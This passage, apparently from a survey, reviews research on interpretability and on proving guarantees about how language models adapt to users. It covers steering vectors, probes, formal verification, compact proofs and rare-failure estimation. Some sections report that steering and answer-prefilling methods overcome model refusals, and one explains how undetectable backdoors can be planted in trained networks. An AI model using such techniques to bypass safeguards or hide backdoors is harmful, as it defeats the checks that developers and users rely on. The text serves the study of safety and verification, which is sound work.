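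A year later, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by Todd and colleagues described attention heads whose outputs seem to represent a whole task. The researchers gave a model pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". They averaged the output of each of a few heads over many such prompts and summed the averages to get a *function vector*. When they inserted this vector into the model as it processed a prompt with no examples, the model often gave the opposite of a new word.

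In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models and found that learning from a few examples depended mostly on the heads that carry function vectors, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. So the copying mechanism is real, but it now looks less important than Olsson and colleagues suggested. Finding a function vector also doesn't show whether the model picked a familiar task or ran a learned algorithm, because either could produce one.

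### When the meaning comes too late

A transformer works through its layers for all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, and a token's activations in one layer can draw only on results from earlier layers. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, argue that this causes some models to misread their context. Suppose a prompt mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a financial institution. If the question draws on "bank" in layers 10 to 20, but the model only works out in layer 25 that it is a riverbank, the right meaning comes too late. (The layer numbers are invented.)

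The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B on ambiguous words, on false announcements that a country had renamed its capital, and on clues to a person's gender. They added as many as five unrelated sentences to each prompt. Accuracy fell sharply, although even the longest prompts had only about 200 tokens.

Several experiments suggested that context stops affecting whether the model answers correctly after about the middle layer. One used the *logit lens*, which turns activations from an intermediate layer directly into next-token scores. From about layer 20, these scores distinguished the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. In other experiments, blocking attention to the clue reduced accuracy and blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised it, but only when the blocking was in the first half of the layers.

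They then copied the activations for words such as "bank" from a late layer back into an early layer of the same prompt. This raised accuracy on all three sets of questions. The improvement remained when they held the copied activations fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing doesn't explain it.

Random changes to the activations helped far less, but they were only about 1% or 5% as large as the activations. Replacing an activation is usually a much bigger change, so activations from an unrelated word would have been a better comparison. Lepori and colleagues also counted a pair of questions as fixed if any combination of layers worked. A developer can't repair a model this way, because choosing the combination requires knowing the right answer.

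If this explanation is correct, a model can work out what a line in a profile means and still answer as if it hadn't. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may avoid some of these errors, because once they have written the right meaning, they can use it from the first layer onward. The experiments didn't test whether writing out the reasoning helps.

### Repeating a claim may not help

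Some answers also stay the same even when the model has processed the context correctly. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies contexts that repeat the same claim many times. The model's internal state settles at a point that depends on the question, rather than continuing to move towards the claim. With enough repetition, the prediction is certain to change for some questions, but for others no number of repetitions will change it.

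For example, suppose the asserted answer starts 3 points behind the model's own answer in next-token score, and each repetition moves it half the remaining distance to some limit. If the limit is 1 point behind, the asserted answer never catches up, but if the limit is 1 point ahead, it draws level after two repetitions and leads after three. If only two answers are possible, an answer that stays 1 point behind still has a probability of about 27%, so software that samples tokens according to their probabilities would return it about that often.

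For repeated sentences, this breaks a condition of the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which requires each further sentence to add at least a fixed amount of evidence. But it doesn't refute the mixture account, because an exact copy of a sentence adds little evidence beyond the original. An attacker who writes a new sentence each time may not face the same limit.

### Values from a prompt and values from training

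A profile in the prompt may say that the user values tradition, but models also express values without such a prompt because of how developers trained them. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models use the same components to express prompted and unprompted values. They collected 26,334 real questions where values might be relevant. Qwen2.5-7B and several other open models answered these questions with no system prompt, and with prompts to prioritise one of ten values, such as security or achievement.

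GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The average activations for answers that expressed it, minus the average for answers that didn't, gave an "intrinsic" vector and a "prompted" vector for each value. The two vectors pointed in partly the same direction.

To test the parts of the vectors that differ, the researchers removed the overlap. For example, if the intrinsic vector were (2, 0) and the prompted vector (2, 1.5), removing the overlap from the prompted vector would leave (0, 1.5). They added each vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much more strongly the model expressed the value. These are the average increases over ten values and five languages.

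| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the overlap removed, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic vector kept 27%. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that a prompt adds something of its own. In free-form answers, however, both vectors kept about half their effect, so the difference may have as much to do with filling in questionnaires as with values.

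Part of what a prompt adds seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. For each of ten values, the researchers subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding their average made models follow other instructions more often, including requests for a particular grammatical gender in translations and prompts designed to override safety training. It had almost no effect on instructions the models lacked the ability to follow, such as strict formatting rules.

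Some of this result probably comes from the method. A model told to prioritise security disobeys the system prompt if its answer doesn't express security, so the difference between the two groups of answers measures obedience as well as the value. The researchers also added the vector directly, so their experiments don't show that an ordinary line about tradition makes a model more obedient in general.

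In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They found that answers vary with small changes in wording but stay close to a stable centre, which they attribute to the model's weights. This pattern could come from one mechanism or from several that usually produce the same answer, and only experiments on the model's activations could show which.

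### What a model infers about its user

Models also adapt to things that users never state, such as their education or income. Several researchers have trained probes to predict such attributes from activations, and have taken high scores as evidence that the model keeps a representation of its user. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one that claimed models represent their users' demographics. Some of the four claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained the results behind others. A high score for a user attribute is therefore weak evidence of such a representation until someone has checked how well the text alone predicts that attribute.

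A model's activations may also reflect the wording of a user's profile more than the user's tastes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined written profiles of users in a recommendation system. Editing a profile moved the model's activations smoothly in a consistent direction. But when the researchers clustered 1,500 users by the activations their profiles produced, the clusters matched the main genre each user had reviewed (romance, crime or action) almost no better than chance, scoring 0.0008 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clusters followed the profiles' wording. Clustering picks out the largest differences, so smaller ones could still contain information about taste.

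In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further and tried to change what a model infers, using a four-step method.

1. After a real conversation, ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their level of education, and record the probability of each choice.
2. Compress the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
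3. Add these numbers, in a suitable form, to the activations of a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation.
4. Adjust the compression and the way of adding the numbers until the copy answers the questions about the user as the original did.

To change the inferred gender, for example, they added the average difference between the 128 numbers for users the model inferred to be men and those for users it inferred to be women. In Llama 3.1 8B, such changes flipped 78% of the answers about the target attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector of the same size. In two other models, they outperformed ordinary steering by 23 and 13 percentage points.

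The method is less precise than these figures suggest. In Llama, changing one attribute also flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve. A developer who used the method to correct the model's estimate of a pupil's age might also change what the model infers about her education or intentions. The researchers also trained the method on multiple-choice questions about the user, which gave it an advantage in a test that used such questions. Their evidence that it can change open-ended answers, such as film recommendations, consists mostly of examples.

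Asking a model to choose an age group may also produce a guess that did not affect its earlier answers. The best evidence that such inferences do affect answers is that changing the model's inference about a user's intent changed whether it refused the same request. This fits the earlier finding that a model refused requests on unrelated subjects from a self-described safecracker.

### Forecasting a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions

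Researchers have found similar directions for traits of the model itself. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews studies in which steering a model along such a direction, often called a *persona vector*, strengthened, weakened or reversed a trait such as sycophancy. If these vectors can also be used to measure traits, a developer could check whether a system prompt gives the model unwanted traits before anyone talks to the chatbot.

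Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool of this kind for Llama 3.2 3B. To get a vector for empathy, they took the model's average activations for responses to compassionate system prompts and subtracted the average for responses to cold ones. The tool scores a new system prompt for empathy by measuring how far the activations at its last token lie along this vector.

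They then had another model write prompts that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 34% to 90% of the variation in scores, with hallucination the lowest. They had chosen the layer that gave the best results on these same prompts, which tends to inflate such figures. More seriously, they compared the scores with what the prompts asked for instead of how the chatbot behaved. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

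Eighty people then designed chatbots for emotional support and predicted their traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge their chatbots, but there is no record of how the chatbots behaved, so the scores could be wrong instead. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a more direct check, which compares such vectors with a model's choices, such as how much money it shares in a game.

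People who saw the scores trusted their chatbot more than people who didn't (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7), but felt no better able to predict its unintended behaviour. The difference in trust was the only significant one among ten comparisons. If there were no real differences in ten independent comparisons, at least one would look significant 40% of the time. If the increase is real, the tool may encourage unwarranted trust.

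### Steering can reach states that no prompt reaches

Much of this evidence comes from steering, although most users can only send text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, steering puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce.

Suppose the model's internal state were a point on a line, and every prompt put it at a whole number. A step of random length from one of these points would almost surely land between whole numbers, at a state no prompt produces. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but the prompts still correspond to separate points in a continuous space.

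1. Take two prompts. Measure the squared distance between the steered activation for one and the ordinary activation for the other.
2. For common designs, this distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that near any point it equals an infinite polynomial.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Finding a single set of weights for which the distance isn't zero rules out the first case, and the researchers construct one.
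4. Weights drawn at random at the start of training therefore almost surely avoid an exact match. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a finite amount of ordinary training doesn't change this.

The theorem covers random steering vectors and those that researchers get by subtracting average activations. Someone could choose a vector that exactly reproduces one state of another prompt, but the states would almost surely differ at the next token.

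An exact match is a very strict requirement. If a developer multiplied the steering vector by one billionth, the theorem would still apply, though the model's answers would almost never change. The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered state is from the nearest state that a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

The proof also assumes perfect precision, but computers round numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a token has 3,584 activations in each layer. If each is stored in 16 bits, at most 2^57,344 combinations are possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible 3,674-token prompts than combinations, so some different prompts must lead to identical activations at their last token. The argument about separate points therefore can't apply unchanged to a real computer, though this doesn't show that prompts can reach steered states. Mishra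 and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounding, although a test on a model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

The main experiments used three models with about a billion weights or fewer. A search algorithm recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token for every steered activation. Replacing each steered activation with the nearest one that a token could produce usually gave back the original prompt, and the model then responded as if it had never been steered. The search covers only prompts of the same length.

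They also tried longer prompts with up to 64 examples of a model complying with requests it would normally refuse. With 32 or 64 examples, the model complied more often, as it did under steering. Yet its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. The prompts and the steering vector both reduced refusals, but through different internal states.

Only the answer matters to a user, and a change in the model's internal state may not change it. If the scores of two possible tokens go from 3.0 and 1.0 in one state to 2.9 and 1.1 in another, the probability of the first token falls from 88% to 86%. Software that always picks the most probable token would choose that token in both states. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compared prompts with a standard form of steering and a newer one in nine models.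 These are average scores out of 100.

| Intended behaviour | Prompt | Standard steering | Newer steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Answer in German | 96.6 | 94.7 | 97.1 |
| Answer in Arabic | 93.0 | 64.1 | 86.1 |
| Humour | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Informal tone | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Comply instead of refusing | 8.4 | 77.7 | 90.5 |

Prompts and steering worked about equally well for a formal tone and for German. Prompts did better for Arabic and humour, but much worse at overcoming refusals. However, a low score applies only to the prompts the researchers tried. Mishra and colleagues used a simple method that controls how the model's answer begins. In six of seven models, it overcame refusals 77% to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 98% or more for steering. In the seventh, which was specially trained against such attacks, the method never worked, but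 steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

These rates come from searching the answers for certain phrases, so they may count some unhelpful answers as successes. The trick also requires control over the start of the answer, which not every service allows. Even so, the results for six of the models show that a developer can't dismiss a successful steering experiment just because no prompt produces the same activations. Such an experiment isn't enough to predict that a given text attack will work, though, as the result for the seventh model shows.

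### Do the findings hold in new contexts?

A finding about activations is useful for a guarantee only if it holds for contexts that the researchers didn't use to derive it. For example, the value vectors that Han and colleagues derived from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The prompted vectors raised questionnaire scores by 1.5 to 2.7 points in those languages, compared with 2.4 in English. The parts unique to the intrinsic vectors were less dependable, raising scores by 1.3 points in French but lowering them by 0.6 in Korean.

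Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes for user attributes work when users don't state the attribute. Probes trained on artificial prompts that each began with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts in three models. On natural conversations, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43. Probes trained on natural conversations scored at least 0.70 on other natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the artificial prompts. Some of the first set's drop on natural conversations may reflect a change in what counted as correct. Those conversations have no planted attribute, so the researchers used the model's own guess as the correct answer.

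A probe's score can fall in a new setting because the data contain less information, even if the model represents that information about as well as before. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then changed the kind of data. One probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling on that score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data were less informative. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The models' prediction errors still became 12 to 15 times as large, so the stable internal representation did not indicate stable performance.

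For the tutor, a developer might use a probe to recognise children and switch on the age-appropriate word list. The easiest way to train the probe is on profiles that state an age. The probe could then pass every test on such profiles and still miss many of the children who never mention their age.

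## What understanding of the mechanism would make a guarantee possible?

To guarantee anything about a large language model's behavior in untested contexts, a developer needs to know that it handles them in the same way as the tested ones. The model's weights determine whether it does, but nobody can yet find this out by examining them.

### Why the weights alone are not enough

Even someone who has the weights can't run the model on every context, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out.

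*Formal verification* avoids this problem by calculating with whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, copies it into two internal units, and outputs the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. A simple verifier calculates only that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. If it splits the input range in half and checks each half separately, the result narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5. More splits narrow it further, but with 30 inputs, halving every range once gives about a billion cases. The best tools also track how the units depend on the input, which lets them prove that the output here is always 0 without splitting, but they still have to split cases in larger networks.

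Probably no fast method can verify every neural network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of networks that encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle has up to 100 yes/no variables and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the network can produce a certain output only if some choice of values meets all the conditions. A fast method for verifying all such networks would solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

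Theoretical results also suggest that transformers can be hard to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies an idealised kind in which attention picks out a single position. It proves that checking whether two such transformers accept the same texts can require memory that grows exponentially with their size. It also cites a 2026 proof that no algorithm can verify every transformer with ordinary softmax attention if the precision of its numbers is unlimited. Real models have limited precision, so the second result doesn't apply to them directly. The first relies on transformers that contain enormous counters, and ordinary ones may be easier to verify.

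Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give an idea of the current scale. The competition set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, including these:

| Network | Weights | Numbers in the input | What a tool must prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label |
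| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to certain pixels, from one to all of them, don't change the label |

The vision transformers have two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A language model with 7 billion weights is more than 90,000 times as large as these transformers. Verification tools can handle some networks much bigger than these transformers, but this is easier when few inputs can vary, as with the image generators.

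The text classifiers are less relevant to a tutor than they seem. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that reads this list. The box covers rewordings that the researchers generated in advance, so a pupil's own wording could fall outside it.

In 2025, the winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues also found that a counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore fail to hold in borderline cases for the program that actually runs.

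### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

Verification is even harder if someone has sabotaged the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change the program's decision. It can then get any application approved by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

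Their first method uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program behaves normally unless the insignificant digits contain a valid signature for the rest of the application, in which case it reverses its decision. Someone who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the sabotaged program differs from the original. The method works for any model, but someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

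The second method withstands that kind of inspection, although Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of network. The company uses the agreed training method and the correct data, but it chooses the supposedly random starting numbers to plant a backdoor. Even if the bank examines the weights, the data and the starting numbers, it can't detect the backdoor unless it can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

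This also limits what anyone can prove about honest networks of these types. A fast method that often certified honest networks as free of such weaknesses, but never certified a sabotaged one, would distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out. Any fast method that never certifies a sabotaged network must therefore also fail to certify almost all honest ones.

Nobody has shown that the second method works for a large transformer trained on text, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. A buyer who distrusts the supplier could ask for proof that the training was honest, for example by supplying the random numbers. Adding noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. The signature backdoor can survive a short period of extra training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors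 Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without first detecting them.

### A proof that uses an explanation

For honest models of other kinds, knowing how the model works can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed this on a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and 8,320 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer was trained from a different random starting point, and on average they gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible lists.

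The simplest way to prove that accuracy is to try every list. Each of the four numbers can take 64 values, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This is feasible for four numbers, but each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64.

The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives each number in the list a weight and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The weight grows about 3.4-fold when the number rises by one. If the list is 10, 25, 40, 7, almost all the weight falls on 40. If the list contains both 39 and 40, 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39, which is usually enough for the model to answer 40.

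This structure makes it unnecessary to check every list. Consider how far the right answer's score is ahead of some wrong answer's score. Apart from a positive factor that doesn't affect which is ahead, this lead is a sum with one contribution from each number in the list. Suppose 40 and the final 7 together contribute +5, 10 contributes −1, and 25 contributes −2. (These numbers are invented.)

- For 10, 10, 40, 7 the lead is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.
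- For 25, 25, 40, 7 the lead is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.
- For 10, 25, 40, 7 the lead is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, halfway between the other two.

If the model gets the first two lists right, it must also get the third right. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations, each with a few possible arrangements. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

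This shorter proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% with about one four-millionth of the work. It can't establish that the models are right on the remaining lists, of which there are about 790,000, although they get nearly all of these right too. The proof proceeds case by case, so it also identifies which lists it covers.

### How the unexplained part weakens the proof

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The shortest avoid checking every combination of three numbers by finding the worst case for each part of the model separately, then adding the worst cases together. This can give a total that no combination produces.

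Suppose one part of the model adds 10 points to the right answer's lead when the largest number is high, and another part subtracts 9 points in the same case. Otherwise, neither part changes the lead. Their combined effect is always 1 or 0. A proof that finds each part's worst case separately gets 0 and −9, which add up to −9, so the proof fails. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the largest number can combine their effects before looking for the worst case. Combining the effects first raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

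The table shows averages over the 151 models. The last column counts the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the explanation. Without any explanation, they would need to look up 64 scores for each of the 16,777,216 lists, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
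| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check lists of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Add separate worst cases, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention pattern, with corrections | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last proof takes more calculations than the two before it because the models are so small. Its advantage would appear only in larger models.

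The attention pattern shows most clearly how the unexplained part of a model can ruin a proof. It comes from multiplying several tables of weights, and the product is almost entirely one simple pattern, with a strength of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest. Simplifying the product therefore loses little. But when the researchers simplified each table before multiplying and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

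The same problem would be worse in a larger model. Suppose 100 components each have an unexplained effect of up to 0.1 points on the right answer's lead. In the worst case, together they reduce the lead by 10 points. If the effects are independent and as likely to help as to hurt, their total is typically no more than about 1 point. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the effects don't all change the lead in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate.

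Their results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs, but the problem was extremely easy. The task has an exact definition, every list is equally likely, and the models lack the layers that hold most of the weights in an ordinary transformer. The researchers found no short explanation for the part of the model that copies numbers, and they acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the models.

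### Certified explanations of part of a model

More recently, researchers have tried to prove that an explanation of a model's behaviour is accurate, instead of proving directly that the model performs well. They often explain a behaviour by identifying a *circuit*, a small part of the network that seems to produce it. They usually test the circuit on a sample of inputs while holding the rest of the network at fixed values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace this test with a proof.

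They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, give both the same input, and use a verifier called α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount for any input in a region. They can also prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's when the activations outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in that region. α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026.

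In their experiments on standard image networks, even infinitesimal changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling stop matching the full network's output. For the tutor, this would be like finding a circuit that correctly predicts the effect of age on every tested profile but fails on a profile that differs trivially from one of them.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness: a method for finding circuits may not reliably select the same components. It excludes components whose selection is unstable and provably guarantees that the selection of the rest is stable. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than those from ordinary methods. In one example, the circuit for recognising an African crocodile kept units that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. However, a stable circuit can still leave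 out something that affects the answer.

Applying a method like Hadad's to text would require choosing a region to verify. Verifiers handle continuous regions well, but most points in a region of activations don't correspond to any prompt. A proof for the whole region would cover the real prompts in it, but the attempt to prove it might fail because of activations that no user could produce.

### Estimates without proof

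If adding up worst cases gives useless bounds, one alternative is to estimate what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing this approach, which it calls *heuristic arguments*. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. They hope this will be easier than full interpretability or formal verification.

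Suppose the tutor gives a child an unsuitable answer only if two components fail at once, and each fails in one context in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both happen in one context in a million. Now suppose an analyst finds that the failures occur only with very long histories, which make up 1% of contexts, and that each component then fails 10% of the time. If nothing else links the failures, both happen in 1% of those contexts, or one in 10,000 of all contexts, which is a hundred times the first estimate.

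Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can be overturned by a new fact, and its accuracy depends on whether the analyst has noticed the important connections. ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to find by sampling, or that occur in situations developers can't easily sample. Its researchers caution that this isn't straightforward, and neither is their other goal of explaining why a model makes its predictions.

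ARC has studied a simple version of the first problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a model will produce a particular token when inputs come from a known distribution. If that probability is far below one in n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no cases, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

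One solution is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the failure and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose one input in a billion causes the failure, and a modified sampler makes each failing input 100 million times more likely to be drawn. About 100 of every 1,000 sampled inputs will then fail. Dividing this 10% by 100 million gives the original rate of one in a billion.

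Another solution is to extrapolate from the model's internal calculations. If the rare token scores 10 points below its strongest rival on average, and the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the rare token will score higher about three times in ten million, even if no sampled input produced it. In ARC's tests on small transformers, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

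Both methods can be badly wrong without any warning. If the modified sampler never produces a certain type of failing input, the estimate leaves out that type. The bell curve may fit ordinary inputs well but not the extreme ones that matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) has since examined the problem for models that act as agents. It notes that some earlier work on language models extrapolated failure rates to larger deployments without constructing a modified sampler.

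### What a guarantee about adaptation would need

None of these methods yet guarantees that a language model will adapt to its user, but together they suggest what a guarantee would require. Suppose the tutor must use simple words with children under thirteen, and the developer wants a guarantee based on how the model works.

1. **The internal variables that carry the context.** The developer needs to find the activations that represent the pupil's age, including when the age is only implied.
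2. **Their effect on behaviour.** Changing those activations must change the choice of words in a known way. A probe that merely predicts age doesn't establish this.
3. **A bound on what the explanation leaves out.** Other parts of the context may also affect the choice of words, and the developer needs to know by how much at most.
4. **A range of contexts and a check.** The developer must say which contexts the explanation covers, and software must recognise when a context falls outside them.
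5. **A specification.** Someone must define "simple words" precisely enough for a program or a grader to apply.

With these in place, the developer can add up the ways the guarantee could fail. Suppose that when the software detects an unfamiliar context, it gives a standard reply that meets the specification. An answer can then break the rule in only three ways. The rates given for them below are invented.

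| What goes wrong | Rate | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The context is covered, but the model has misread the pupil's age | 0.5% | Someone with white-box access and pupils whose real ages are known |
| The model has the right age, but its answer breaks the rule anyway | 0.2% | Someone with white-box access who can also have the answers graded |
| The context isn't covered, and the check misses this | 1% | The provider, or an auditor with access to real conversations |

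The total failure rate is at most 0.5% + 0.2% + 1% = 1.7%. This holds even if the three problems tend to occur together, because the probability that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

But the explanation helps little if the developer only measures these rates on samples. Using the method for clean test runs, the developer would need 817, 2,046 and 408 trials without a failure, or 3,271 in total, to show all three limits with 95% confidence overall. Showing directly that the tutor fails less than 1.7% of the time would take only 175. Both approaches guarantee only an average failure rate.

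An explanation of the mechanism is valuable when it justifies applying evidence from one context to another. Suppose the developer could prove that a profile affects the choice of words only through the model's estimate of the pupil's age, and that this estimate can take only twelve values. A test with one profile would then count for every other profile that leads to the same estimate. To show a failure rate below 1% for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes/no fields, the developer would need 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials without a failure, instead of about 314 million.

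An imperfect proof would still be useful. If everything else in the profile could change the failure rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, the limit for the untested profiles would rise from 1% to 1.3%. Without any bound on these effects, we could not use tests of one profile to draw conclusions about another. The third requirement is therefore the hardest to do without, and it is also the one that the proofs by Gross and colleagues had difficulty meeting.

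The check on contexts could be much easier if the explanation covers profiles with twenty fixed fields and no free text. An ordinary program can recognise these without error, which reduces the 1% to zero. But pupils also ask questions in their own words, and no program can reliably tell whether a question resembles those for which somebody has verified the explanation. A statistical detector of unusual activations could help, but its error rate would be hard to measure for kinds of questions nobody has thought of.

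Software can already enforce a word list without any understanding of the model. An explanation matters more for properties that software can't enforce, such as suitability, but these are the hardest to define. Comparing two answers may avoid this problem. Ladner and colleagues describe the latest version of the competition's specification language, which allows a property to refer to the same network more than once. In principle, someone could specify that replacing "he" with "she" in a profile must leave the choice of words unchanged, without defining a suitable answer.

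### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation can fit everything a researcher has observed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and applied the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed tests of whether they matched the network's internal causes and effects.

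Hadad and colleagues give a toy example of how this can happen. A network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals B. One unit contains B, a second contains A, and a third contains 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise. One circuit takes B from the first unit. Another applies the same "do they differ?" rule to the second and third units, which also gives B. Both circuits are correct for every possible input, and removing a unit from either would break it.

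Either circuit could support a guarantee about outputs. A proof needs an explanation that is accurate throughout the promised range, but it doesn't have to be the only such explanation. Explanations that agree only on the tested inputs are a problem. For example, "the tutor simplifies its language for children" and "the tutor simplifies its language when the profile mentions a school" could both fit every pupil's profile, but they make different predictions about a teacher whose profile mentions a school. More tests can eliminate some false explanations, but ruling out all those that fail somewhere in the range requires a proof or an assumption.

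The choice between circuits can also matter when a developer wants to change the model. Switching off the unit that contains A would break one of the two circuits in the example and leave the other intact.

### What the best dictionaries leave out

Researchers often try to explain large models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. One feature might respond to mentions of childhood. The sum never matches the activation exactly, and the remainder may contain something the model uses.

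In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's approximations, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Later dictionaries may be better, but a low average error wouldn't be enough for a guarantee. A guarantee needs a limit on how much the information the dictionary misses can change an answer in any context the guarantee covers.

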